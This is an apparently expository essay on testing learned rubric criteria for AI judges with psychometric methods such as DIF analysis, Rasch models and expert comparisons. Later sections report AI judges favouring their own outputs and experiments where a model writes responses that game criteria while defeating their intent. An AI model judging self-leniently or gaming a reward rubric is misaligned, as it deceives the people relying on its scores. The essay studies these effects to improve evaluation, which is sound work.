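Suppose a criterion passes 30% of poor responses, 60% of middling ones and 80% of good ones, whatever their length. A developer tests it on 150 long responses (90 good, 40 middling and 20 poor) and 150 short ones (20 good, 40 middling and 90 poor). It passes 68% of the long responses and 45% of the short ones. The whole gap comes from the long responses in this sample being better on average, so the criterion has no DIF. Test makers call a gap like this "impact".

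Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* gives real examples from a maths test that 1,500 students took. On one question, 36% of male students and 30% of female students answered correctly, but the gap nearly vanished when Briggs compared students with similar total scores. On another, female students led by only three percentage points, 79% to 76%. Matching students by total score made that difference more notable, and it just reached the level that test makers call moderate DIF.

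### A worked example

Suppose a learned rubric includes the criterion "gives a thorough answer". A developer asks experts who haven't seen the rubric to rate the overall quality of a large set of responses, then picks 50 long and 50 short ones at each of three quality levels. A judge applies the criterion to all 300.

| Quality | Long: pass / fail | Short: pass / fail | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
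| Low | 30 / 20 | 10 / 40 | 6.0 |
| Middle | 40 / 10 | 20 / 30 | 6.0 |
| High | 45 / 5 | 35 / 15 | 3.9 |

The criterion responds to quality, since the pass rate rises with each quality level in both groups. But long, low-quality responses pass 60% of the time, while short, middle-quality ones pass only 40% of the time.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure compares the groups within each level and pools the results into a common odds ratio. At level *k*, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of long responses that pass and fail, *C* and *D* the same for short responses, and *N* the total. Then

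*α* = Σ (*A<sub>k</sub>D<sub>k</sub>* / *N<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ (*B<sub>k</sub>C<sub>k</sub>* / *N<sub>k</sub>*) = (12 + 12 + 6.75) / (2 + 2 + 1.75) = 5.3

At equal quality, the odds of passing are about five times higher for a long response than for a short one.

Odds ratios are awkward to compare because 5 and 0.2 are equally strong effects in opposite directions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization, therefore converts them to a symmetrical scale called delta:

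Δ = −2.35 ln *α* = −3.9

The minus sign means that the criterion favours long responses. ETS treats DIF as negligible if the absolute value of delta is below 1 or delta is not significantly different from zero, and as large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. In the example, the 95% interval for the absolute value runs from about 2.6 to 5.2, so the DIF is clearly large. If this is one of five equally weighted criteria, it alone gives long responses an average advantage of nearly 7 points out of 100 over short ones of the same quality.

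Weaker effects require much more data. If the true size were 1.5, the interval from 300 responses would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.6, so the developer couldn't tell large DIF from negligible DIF. Testing programmes therefore try to get hundreds or thousands of examinees in each group.

### What a reviewer should do next

Large DIF is a reason to examine a criterion, but not enough reason to delete it. Briggs calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for bias, because an item may measure a second trait that belongs in the test. Thoroughness could easily be such a trait. Long and short responses can earn the same overall rating when the long ones cover more and the short ones make fewer mistakes. The long responses should then pass a thoroughness criterion more often.

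To check this, experts could rate how much of the necessary content each response covers, and the developer could repeat the calculation with responses matched on this narrower measure. If the odds ratio falls to about 1, the criterion measures coverage and should probably stay. If it stays near 5, the judge passes long responses more often than short ones with the same coverage. The developer could then try more specific wording, such as "answers every part of the question", and test again.

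*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can change when models are matched on a narrower measure. The study used HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get AI models to do harmful things. A model passes by refusing. Stewart and colleagues first matched models on overall refusal and found a handful of prompts on which models from different developers still behaved differently. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on refusal of particular kinds of request, such as requests for copyrighted text. The overall score seems to have mixed several traits. A statistical model with three traits also predicted held-out results better than the best model with one (an error of 0.258 against 0.322). Stewart and colleagues caution that developers may still differ in how they handle particular kinds of harm, and one of their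 groups had only 11 models.

Reading a flagged item closely may not reveal why it shows DIF. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 school test items, then looked for the words behind the predictions. Many of the words belonged to minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. The researchers suggest that this is why expert reviews of DIF are often inconclusive. The text explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared.

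### When the advantage changes direction

The DIF in the worked example is roughly uniform, because long responses have an advantage at every quality level. (The odds ratio is lower at the top, but with 50 responses in each cell that could be chance.) Non-uniform DIF varies with quality and can even change direction. Suppose the criterion is "easy to follow", and the judge produces these results:

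| Quality | Long responses that pass | Short responses that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Middle | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| High | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Perhaps weak short answers are cryptic and strong long ones are dense. The advantages at the two ends cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and the Mantel-Haenszel procedure detects no DIF.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log odds of passing as

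*β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*z* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*g* + *β*<sub>3</sub>*zg*

where *z* is quality and *g* is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. The analyst fits the formula with only the first two terms, then adds the third and then the fourth. If the third term improves the fit, the criterion has uniform DIF. If the fourth does, the effect of length depends on quality. The method also uses quality scores directly instead of sorting responses into a few levels.

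### Anchors and purification

Test makers usually match examinees on their total score, which requires no additional measurement. But the total includes any item that has DIF. If three of a rubric's ten criteria reward length, long responses get higher totals than they deserve, and the developer compares them with short responses that are better. The other seven criteria may then look biased against long responses.

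The usual remedy is to match on anchor items, which the analyst has reason to believe are free of DIF. When nobody knows which items those are, analysts often use purification:

1. Match on all the items and test each one for DIF.
2. Take the flagged items out of the matching score.
3. Test every item again using the new score.
4. Stop when two rounds in a row flag the same items.

Halpin (2025), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, discusses a circularity in testing for differential item functioning (DIF). The analyst needs DIF-free items as anchors to find DIF, but must know which items have DIF to choose those anchors. Two-stage purification can work well when few items have DIF, but it wrongly flags too many items once about a quarter of all items are biased in the same direction.

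Halpin's alternative doesn't need anchors. It fits an item response model separately to each group, so each item gives its own estimate of how far apart the two groups' scales are. Suppose five criteria give estimates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and −0.9. The last one pulls the average down to 0.22, below all the others. Halpin's method gives an estimate near 0.5, where most of the criteria agree, and flags the last criterion as an outlier. In theory this can work as long as fewer than half the items have DIF, though Halpin calls that guarantee weak and supports it with simulations.

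Some AI benchmarks go beyond that limit. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of benchmark questions for language models in English and in other languages. After correcting with anchors, it found significant DIF in an average of 48% of questions on MGSM (a maths benchmark) and 32% on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions). On MGSM, the figure reached 63% for Swahili and Telugu. With so many questions affected, it is hard to be confident the anchors were sound. The problem could be as bad or worse for learned criteria, since one model often writes all of them.

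### Which groups to compare

The choice of groups determines which unwanted influences the analysis can find. These are some useful ones for criteria:

| Grouping | What DIF might reveal | An innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The judge rewards extra words | Longer responses cover more |
| Formatting | Headings count as "well reasoned" | Steps really are clearer as a list |
| Source model | The judge favours a familiar style | One model is better at this particular skill |
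| Dialect | Non-standard English counts as "unclear" | The intended reader wouldn't understand it |
| Topic | "Cites sources" penalizes recipes | Some topics do need more evidence |
| Annotator population | Two groups read the wording differently | They legitimately want different things |

Answer length is the obvious first variable to test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer roughly tripled or quadrupled in length, and the rubric-based scores rose with it. This alone doesn't show DIF, since a longer medical answer may contain more useful advice. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), however, found no length bias when judges marked exam answers with rubrics recovered from the exams. Nearly all the benefit of those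 rubrics came from the official answers, and a learned criterion such as "thorough" gives the judge much less to check against than an official answer does.

AI judges may also have trouble with dialect and specialist language. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined the 40 cases in which AI judges and people disagreed most about answers in research interviews. In 19 of them, the speaker had used language specific to a culture or setting without explaining it, such as Marines talking about "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Ten were very short answers like "mm-hmm", which the judges rated lower than people did on most measures. These cases were the worst disagreements, not a random sample, so they can only suggest which groups to test.

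When the groups are annotator populations, both can apply the criterion to the same responses, so the developer doesn't need to match responses on quality as the other groupings require. The developer does need to allow for one population being stricter in general, and can do so by checking whether the populations differ more on this criterion than on the others.

Comparing topics requires a criterion that applies to many prompts. If a criterion belongs to a single prompt, grouping by topic is impossible and the other groupings are usually impractical.

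### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have applied DIF analysis to learned criteria. Researchers have applied it to exam questions and benchmark prompts, and have used closely related methods on AI judges.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared people with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For each question, they matched people and chatbots by their scores on the other questions. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 46 of the 62 questions, while logistic regression, which also required a minimum effect size, flagged 20.

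All 20 were also on the first list, but with the advantage going to the other group. On one chemistry question about a diagram, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, but the Mantel-Haenszel results showed an advantage for the chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as disagreement between the methods, but a reversed sign in one of them seems more likely. The logistic results make more sense. They show chatbots doing worse than equally able students on questions that involve diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations, and better on some that apply a clear chemical rule.

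Developers of criteria could copy one of the study's checks. Fifty times, the researchers replaced the chatbots with a random group of students, so any flag was a false alarm. Logistic regression raised none on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, the false-alarm rate exceeded 10% for only three questions, all of which discriminated very poorly. A developer could similarly split short responses into two random groups and count the flags. However, random students are independent of one another, while 20 runs of one chatbot share its tendencies, so the real comparison is less certain than the false-alarm rate suggests. The same problem arises with 150 long responses if they all come from one or two models.

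### Separating the criterion from the judge

A pass or fail depends on both the criterion's wording and the judge that applies it. If "gives a thorough answer" favours long responses, the cause may be the word "thorough" or this particular judge's bias towards length. Differential rater functioning is the equivalent of DIF for judges. A judge shows it when it marks one group more severely than another for work of the same quality.

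Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine language models this way. The models answered ten survey questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanizes its target. Sachdeva and Boudol used a many-facet Rasch model, in which the log odds of choosing one rating over the next lower one are

*θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ* − *μ*

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is the difficulty of the question, *α* is the severity of the rater, and *τ* is the threshold for that rating. The researchers took *θ* and *δ* from a scale built on ratings by more than 11,000 people. The last term, *μ*, is an adjustment for one model on one question. If a model is equally strict on every question, every *μ* is zero.

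Of the 90 combinations of question and model, 30 had a significant adjustment, far more than chance would produce. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted. They were mostly stricter about "dehumanize", "violence" and "genocide", apparently because they applied those words more literally than people do. A learned rubric that mixes broad and specific criteria could have the same problem.

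Sachdeva and Boudol then replaced the question adjustment with one for the group that a comment targeted. The new adjustment was significant in 82 of 126 combinations. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than expected, and most called comments about gay people hateful less readily than expected. The same method would work for criteria, with responses in place of comments and long and short responses in place of target groups.

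Running several judges would help show whether the problem lies with a judge or with the criterion's wording. If only one judge favours long responses on a criterion, the problem is probably that judge. If all of them do, the wording is a more likely cause, though the judges may share a bias.

Severity alone is not DIF, because a strict judge can be equally strict with both groups. But severity can look like DIF if the judge changes partway through a study. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays and found that all five model upgrades in the study changed severity, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A developer who marks the long responses before an upgrade and the short ones after it could find large DIF in a good criterion.

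Judges also need to be reasonably consistent before any of these comparisons mean much. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* checks this with a graded response model, which extends item response theory from passes and fails to ratings such as 1 to 5. For each version of the judge's prompt, the probability that a response of quality *θ* gets a rating of at least *k* is

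1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*θ* − *β<sub>k</sub>*)</sup>)

If *α* is 2, *θ* is 1 and the threshold *β*<sub>4</sub> is 0.5, the response has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If *β*<sub>5</sub> is 1.5, its chance of a 5 is 27%.

The paper measures how much the spread of quality within each rating varies between the original prompt and slightly altered versions. It treats a coefficient of variation below 0.10 as acceptable. When judging the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60. The paper also estimates how much of the variation in *θ* reflects real differences between responses rather than estimation error. For the understandability of dialogue, that share was between 34% and 53% for all seven judges, well below the 70% that psychometricians usually want.

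This model can't show DIF as it stands, because it assumes a prompt's thresholds are the same for every group of responses. But its results matter for DIF, because random verdicts from an unreliable judge pull the odds ratio towards 1, which can make a biased criterion look fair.

### Self-preference, one criterion at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) is the closest work to a DIF study of criteria. It tests whether judges are more lenient with their own outputs. Its criteria came from existing benchmarks and were not learned, but the method would carry over to learned criteria.

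Two of the benchmarks allowed a program to settle whether a response met each criterion. One contained instructions such as "no commas" and the other contained tests of computer code. Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that a response had really failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They then calculated

self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own outputs / average error rate on unrelated models' outputs

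If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

This test is stricter than DIF because the program has already established that the response failed. In DIF, one group may still be better at the particular skill even after matching on overall quality.

On the coding benchmark, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is probably less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and a ratio of two small error rates can easily be large. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

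Strong models might just make mistakes that are harder to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs into bands by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them, much like matching in a DIF analysis. In the two hardest bands, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, so difficulty can't explain most of its leniency. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest band and 2.0 in the next. It was higher in the easier bands, but those estimates were very uncertain.

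The criteria in the third benchmark, HealthBench, are subjective and can't be checked by a program, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different companies as the reference. With each judge's general leniency accounted for, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama 4 Scout added between two and three points to its own score, and Llama 4 Maverick added almost none.

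A logistic regression then showed that negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault, were more vulnerable to self-preference than positive ones. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were also more vulnerable, while criteria about following instructions showed relatively little bias. These differences are useful to rubric writers, and a single self-preference figure for the whole benchmark would have hidden them.

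The majority vote is a weaker standard than a program. It includes judges from each of the main model families, so some of their self-preference enters the reference. Pombal and colleagues note that this makes the bias look smaller. If all five judges were lenient in the same way, comparing them with the majority vote would not reveal it.

### When every criterion has the same bias

The main weakness of DIF analysis is that, as Briggs points out, if all the items on a test are biased against a group, no score from that test can distinguish the bias from a real difference in ability.

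Suppose a rubric has ten criteria that all behave like the thoroughness criterion in the worked example. The developer has no expert ratings and matches responses on the number of criteria they pass. Among responses that pass exactly seven, the average pass rate per criterion must be 70%, for long and short responses alike. Since the criteria behave identically, each one has that pass rate in both groups. Every odds ratio is therefore 1 and every delta is 0, so the analysis does not detect that the rubric heavily favours long responses.

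Now the developer adds a fair criterion for factual accuracy. Whatever their length, 20% of low-quality responses pass it, as do 40% of middle ones and 70% of high ones. Among responses that pass six of the ten original criteria, most of the long ones are low quality and most of the short ones are high quality, because a short response has to be much better to reach six. If each quality level is equally common and the verdicts are otherwise independent, 27% of these long responses pass the accuracy criterion, compared with 59% of the short ones. The only fair criterion therefore shows large DIF, and purification would remove it from the matching score, making the score worse.

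Learned criteria are especially likely to share a bias because the same model may write them all from the same labels. More sophisticated scoring doesn't remove it. Yazdani and colleagues infer quality from the rubric's own verdicts, so their estimate would inherit any bias that all the criteria share. A matching score based on preference labels would also be biased if the annotators liked long answers.

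### Matching on an outside score

The solution is to match responses on something that doesn't come from the rubric or the labels behind it, such as the expert ratings in the worked example. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that a reliability figure for the whole rubric can't show which way a judge errs on each line, and that finding out requires trusted verdicts for comparison.

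Programs can provide such verdicts with little effort, but mainly for tasks that hardly need rubrics. To judge an explanation of the seasons, the developer would need people. If an expert takes ten minutes to rate a response, rating 300 responses takes 50 hours, or 150 hours with three experts. Correcting overall severity takes fewer human ratings. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. A DIF analysis needs more because it compares groups within each level of quality.

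Most of the cost depends on the number of responses, not the number of criteria. Once experts have rated 300 responses, a developer can test every reusable criterion that applies to them and pay only for the judge's extra verdicts. Testing a shared bank of 1,000 criteria is therefore realistic, although the usual 5% level would flag about 50 by chance. Stewart and colleagues dealt with this problem by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no DIF and flagging only items that exceeded a cut-off based on the largest value in each simulation. Criteria specific to a single prompt would be harder to test because each prompt would need its own few hundred rated responses.

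Outside scores can also make fair criteria appear to show DIF. If long responses are better on average and the expert ratings are noisy, a long response with a middling rating is more likely than a short one with the same rating to be a good response that the expert underrated. It will therefore tend to pass more criteria. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this error.

Matching responses by expert rating still hides part of a criterion's bias if the experts share that bias. If experts overrate long answers, for example, a long response they rate "middle" is worse than a short one with the same rating. Asking for narrower judgments, such as the number of factual errors in a response, leaves less room for this bias than asking how good the response is.

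## Do criteria that predict preferences also measure quality?

A criterion can predict labels, work with several judges and work the same way for long and short responses, yet still miss much of what makes a response good. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure reflects the trait it is meant to measure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from that literature to rubrics. Construct underrepresentation means that the rubric leaves out part of quality, as when a rubric for the seasons question has no criterion about the cause. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than quality, such as length, affects the scores. A developer with a good outside score can use a DIF analysis to find the length effect, but not to find a missing criterion.

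Developers rarely test construct validity directly. They usually report that judges agree on the verdicts or that the criteria predict preference labels. Less often, they report that responses can't easily earn high scores by exploiting the criteria's wording. All three properties are useful, but a rubric can have any one without the others.

### Agreement, prediction and resistance to exploitation

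Roy and colleagues measured all three properties for criteria from six methods on four preference datasets. The table gives some of their results. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Prediction is the share of held-out pairs that a regression on the criterion scores labeled correctly. The last column shows how often deliberate attempts to exploit a criterion succeeded.

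| Source of the criteria, and dataset | Agreement | Labels predicted | Successful exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse Constitutional AI, HH-RLHF | 0.81 | 58% | 69% |
| AgentEval, HH-RLHF | 0.81 | 60% | 30% |
| Auto-Rubric, UltraFeedback | 0.24 | 71% | 33% |
| CritiQ, UltraFeedback | 0.51 | 82% | 35% |

AgentEval writes its criteria from a description of the task, and CritiQ was designed for finding good training data. On HH-RLHF, the two sets of criteria looked almost identical in agreement and prediction, but one was more than twice as easy to exploit. On UltraFeedback, they were about equally easy to exploit but differed on every other measure.

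Filtering by agreement brought CalibratedRubric's verdicts closer to human ones, but judges can agree because they share a bias, and predicting labels is evidence of quality only to the extent that the labels reflect it. Resistance to exploitation is also an imperfect test, since a criterion may be hard to exploit only because it rarely applies.

Auto-Rubric's criteria seem to predict preferences well but do poorly on another measure. Averaged over the datasets, they had the lowest exploit rate of the six original sources (30%) and the highest accuracy when a judge used them to predict labels (68.7%). But on UltraFeedback, only 3% of them applied to a typical prompt. Each of the six sources came first on at least one of the 11 measures that Roy and colleagues used.

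### How PReMISE selects criteria

The sixth method is *PReMISE* itself, which finds criteria that apply to many prompts. It works like this:

1. A model reads 1,000 preference pairs and lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the responses in each pair differ.
2. The system groups criteria with similar meanings. A model merges two of them only if no response could score high on one and low on the other.
3. The system keeps criteria that came up often and picks 20 with different meanings.

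On UltraFeedback, merging reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Of these, 40 combined at least ten earlier criteria, and the final 20 came from those 40.

This procedure favours criteria that separate many pairs, regardless of whether the chosen or the rejected response scores higher. These include criteria like brevity that may have no external discrimination. Roy and colleagues therefore had a model score both responses in the discovery pairs on each candidate criterion, and dropped the criteria on which the chosen response didn't score higher often enough.

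The results were tested on up to 3,000 other pairs from each dataset, with three judges and two ways of judging. Selection by direction raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The test pairs weren't used to develop the criteria, so the gain isn't due to overfitting.

Accuracy rose by more than 10 points on average on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, but by only about 1.4 points on the three datasets with human labels. Selection by direction may work best where the labels are consistent, or a model may recover another model's preferences more easily than human preferences.

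The criteria compare less favorably with using no criteria at all. In the table, the judge either gives one verdict after reading the whole list of criteria or scores each criterion before deciding. The table omits DeepSeek-V3's criterion-by-criterion results because that judge often failed to use the required answer format when it had no criteria.

| Judge | No criteria | Before selection | After selection |
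| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, one verdict | 67.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, one verdict | 70.3 | 67.9 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, by criterion | 70.5 | 66.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, one verdict | 66.4 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, by criterion | 68.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The unselected criteria made every judge less accurate, and selecting among them recovered most of the lost accuracy. Over these five rows, accuracy averages 68.7% without criteria and 68.5% with the selected ones. Qwen3-32B, the weakest judge, did better with no criteria than with the selected ones in both of its rows. When it scored criterion by criterion, it also did no better with any other method's criteria than with none. Roy and colleagues suggest that smaller judges lack the capacity to use a long rubric well. That may be right, but even the larger judges gained less than a point.

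Selection also narrowed what the criteria measure. To count how many different things a rubric measures, Roy and colleagues use its effective dimensionality,

*D* = exp(−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the variation in scores that lies along the *i*-th independent direction. Two uncorrelated criteria with equal variation give a *D* of 2. If their correlation is 0.9, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05 and *D* is only 1.2. On UltraFeedback, selection by direction reduced *D* from 15 to 11, and the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58% to 34%. Some of the lost criteria were presumably useless. Others may have described parts of quality that the labels didn't reward, and a method that selects on labels can't distinguish these from the useless ones.

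### High scores for the wrong reasons

Roy and colleagues use the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics for 30 days to show how a vague rubric can fail. If a chatbot fluently tells a customer that the limit is 60 days, a judge told to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give that answer a high score.

To measure how often this kind of thing can happen, they had one model write responses intended to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A judge scored each response out of ten. A third model, the verifier, didn't see those scores and checked whether the response really violated the criterion's intent. With *N* attempts on a criterion,

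exploit rate = (responses that score at least 7 and violate the intent) / *N*

They made 500 attempts per criterion. The rate was 46.4% for the criteria that *PReMISE* had discovered, before any selection by direction.

Roy and colleagues then had a model rewrite the criteria using a fixed set of edits. The model could add a condition for when a criterion applies, split a criterion that covers several things, or cap the score of a response with a fatal flaw. For instance, it might add a rule to a criterion that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 5, so that any response with a verifiably false claim gets at most 2. They accepted an edit only if it lowered the exploit rate on development data without reducing the judges' agreement.

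| Version of the criteria | Exploit rate | Agreement | Accuracy on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovered | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Rewritten, agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Rewritten, agreement ignored | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

Rewriting the criteria removed more than a fifth of the successful exploits but hardly changed accuracy on the labels, which is good evidence that prediction and resistance to exploitation are separate. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have had no reason to rewrite the criteria, but the reduction in exploits could matter a great deal once a model is trained to score highly on them.

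The exploit rates are approximate. Three people checked the verifier on 42 high-scoring responses, of which it had flagged 22. By majority vote, they confirmed 16 of those and found three exploits it had missed. The verifier therefore overcounted slightly in that sample, and the fall from 46.4% to 36.0% is more trustworthy than either figure. A better attacker could also find exploits that this one missed.

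Comparing exploit rates across methods is harder. Roy and colleagues point out that a specific criterion gives the attacker a definite target. It is hard to say what would violate a criterion like "helpful", so a vague rubric can look more robust than a precise one.

### Learned criteria against expert criteria

If labels are an unreliable standard, the obvious alternative is to compare learned criteria with expert-written ones. Researchers have done this in at least three ways: matching the criteria themselves, comparing the scores they produce, and testing whether both sets are equally useful.

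For the pairs in RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria that five existing methods wrote from the prompt with those written by human experts. The best method, which had help from general criteria that people supplied, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and the worst recovered 26.3%. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh, since a criterion that the experts left out can still be sensible.

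The accuracy advantage of human criteria, described earlier, is better evidence that the model-written rubrics lacked something important. In one comparison, it held for all seven judges. Gemini 3 Flash matched 75.4% of the preferences with two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubric. Sampling up to 32 model-written rubrics per prompt didn't close the gap.

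In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human criteria required the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer based on an invented rate of 3%. This omission is an example of construct underrepresentation, and someone who examined only the listed criteria would not see it.

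With the best judges, the human criteria agreed with about 85% of the preference labels. The two sources are fairly separate, since the experts hadn't seen the responses and the preferences came from existing datasets. This level of agreement may not be typical, though, because in many of these pairs the weaker response looks more impressive, so the labels are less likely to reflect the common bias toward impressive-looking responses.

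*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) measures the match in the other direction. Its framework, GER-Eval, calculates the share of a model's criteria that correspond to a human one. Five models wrote criteria for two sets of chatbot responses and two sets of summaries. When the models saw only a task description, an average of 78% of their criteria had a human counterpart. When they also saw examples of good and bad outputs, chosen by human ratings, the average was 77%. The examples raised Llama 3.3's share from 73% to 94% and lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%.

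Contrasting examples, the closest thing in that study to learning from preference pairs, didn't bring the criteria closer to human ones on average. High scores are easy to get on this measure, since a list with only one criterion would score 100% if that criterion matched.

The same criterion can measure different things depending on whether a person or a model applies it. When the models applied the human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for the chatbot responses, around 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. Yet GPT-4o was very consistent on the biomedical summaries when it used its own criteria, giving matching scores with and without worked examples 92% of the time.

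*RubricRAG* (2026) instead measures how similar generated rubrics are, in wording and meaning, to human-written ones from HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a set of rubrics for research reports. Models captured the broad intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped only modestly. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions, or training it on human rubrics, gave the highest similarity. Part of that improvement may be in style, since a model shown several physicians' rubrics will naturally write in the same way.

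### Do the scores agree?

Two rubrics with different wording can rank responses in the same order, and for most purposes the order is what matters. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) scored eight responses to each task with both a generated rubric and an expert one, then correlated the two rankings.

The method doesn't use preference labels. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then looks for omissions. In one step, a model writes a response that satisfies every criterion, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric says what the response still lacks. Finally, the system removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

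The table gives the average rank correlation over four benchmarks with expert rubrics. It also gives accuracy on RubricBench's human preferences, counting only pairs where a rubric's two scores differed by more than 0.10.

| Method | Correlation with expert scores | Accuracy on preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRubrics | 0.17 | 57.5% |
| QSRG, a generator trained on preferences | 0.25 | 52.9% |
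| An AI agent free to choose its own procedure | 0.32 | 59.3% |
| Recursive rubric decomposition | 0.39 | 58.7% |
| Rubricon | 0.43 | 59.8% |

The two columns lead to different conclusions. On preferences, the top four methods are within about two points of one another, and each figure has a standard error of nearly two. On expert scores, the best correlation is two and a half times the worst. OpenRubrics beats QSRG on preferences but does worse on expert scores. The columns differ partly because they cover different tasks. Also, OpenRubrics and QSRG received only the prompt, while the other methods could read sample responses and any reference material that experts had supplied.

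The most practical test used the criteria as a training reward. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 1,200 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with rubrics from recursive rubric decomposition. On 500 other prompts, scored with physicians' rubrics, the Rubricon version did 4.5% better than the other trained version and 20.5% better than the original model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because training tends to reveal criteria that a model can easily satisfy without giving good answers. The result still depends on the physicians' rubrics as the final standard.

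### How good are expert criteria?

Tkachenko and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that expert-written criteria are a gold standard. They left out the chemistry tasks in one benchmark because the expert criteria were vague or required inconsistent numerical precision. They also found that physicians' responses for HealthBench didn't score highly under the benchmark's own physician-written criteria. Either the physicians wrote mediocre responses or their criteria left out some of what they value in practice.

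Aich and colleagues set out to classify what goes wrong. Their taxonomy came from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some human and some generated, and has nine kinds of failure. The examples here apply them to the seasons question:

| Failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Subjective language | "The explanation is suitable for children" |
| Ungrounded verification | "All the astronomy is correct", without the facts to check against |
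| Bundled requirements | "Accurate, brief and friendly" as one pass or fail |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about what causes the seasons |
| Rigidity | "Uses a lamp and an orange", when another comparison would do |
| Redundancy | "Easy to read" and "uses clear language" |
| Hackability | "Mentions at least ten facts about the Earth" |
| Misalignment | "Cites scientific papers" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for a friendly tone and one for the right cause |

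They then tested whether measurements of a rubric can reveal these failures before anyone uses it. They took 60 expert rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line tasks, and introduced each of the first eight failures separately into half of every rubric's criteria, which made 480 damaged versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with a quarter and three-quarters of the criteria damaged, which added 240 for a total of 720.

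One of the 17 measurements is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. If *n* out of *N* panel members call a criterion essential,

ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

With a panel of five, four votes give a ratio of 0.6 and two votes give −0.2. Making criteria hackable lowered the average ratio sharply, while adding duplicates raised a separate redundancy score and left the ratio about the same. A simple classifier identified the failure from the pattern of changes in the 480 versions 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model that read the rubrics was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound.

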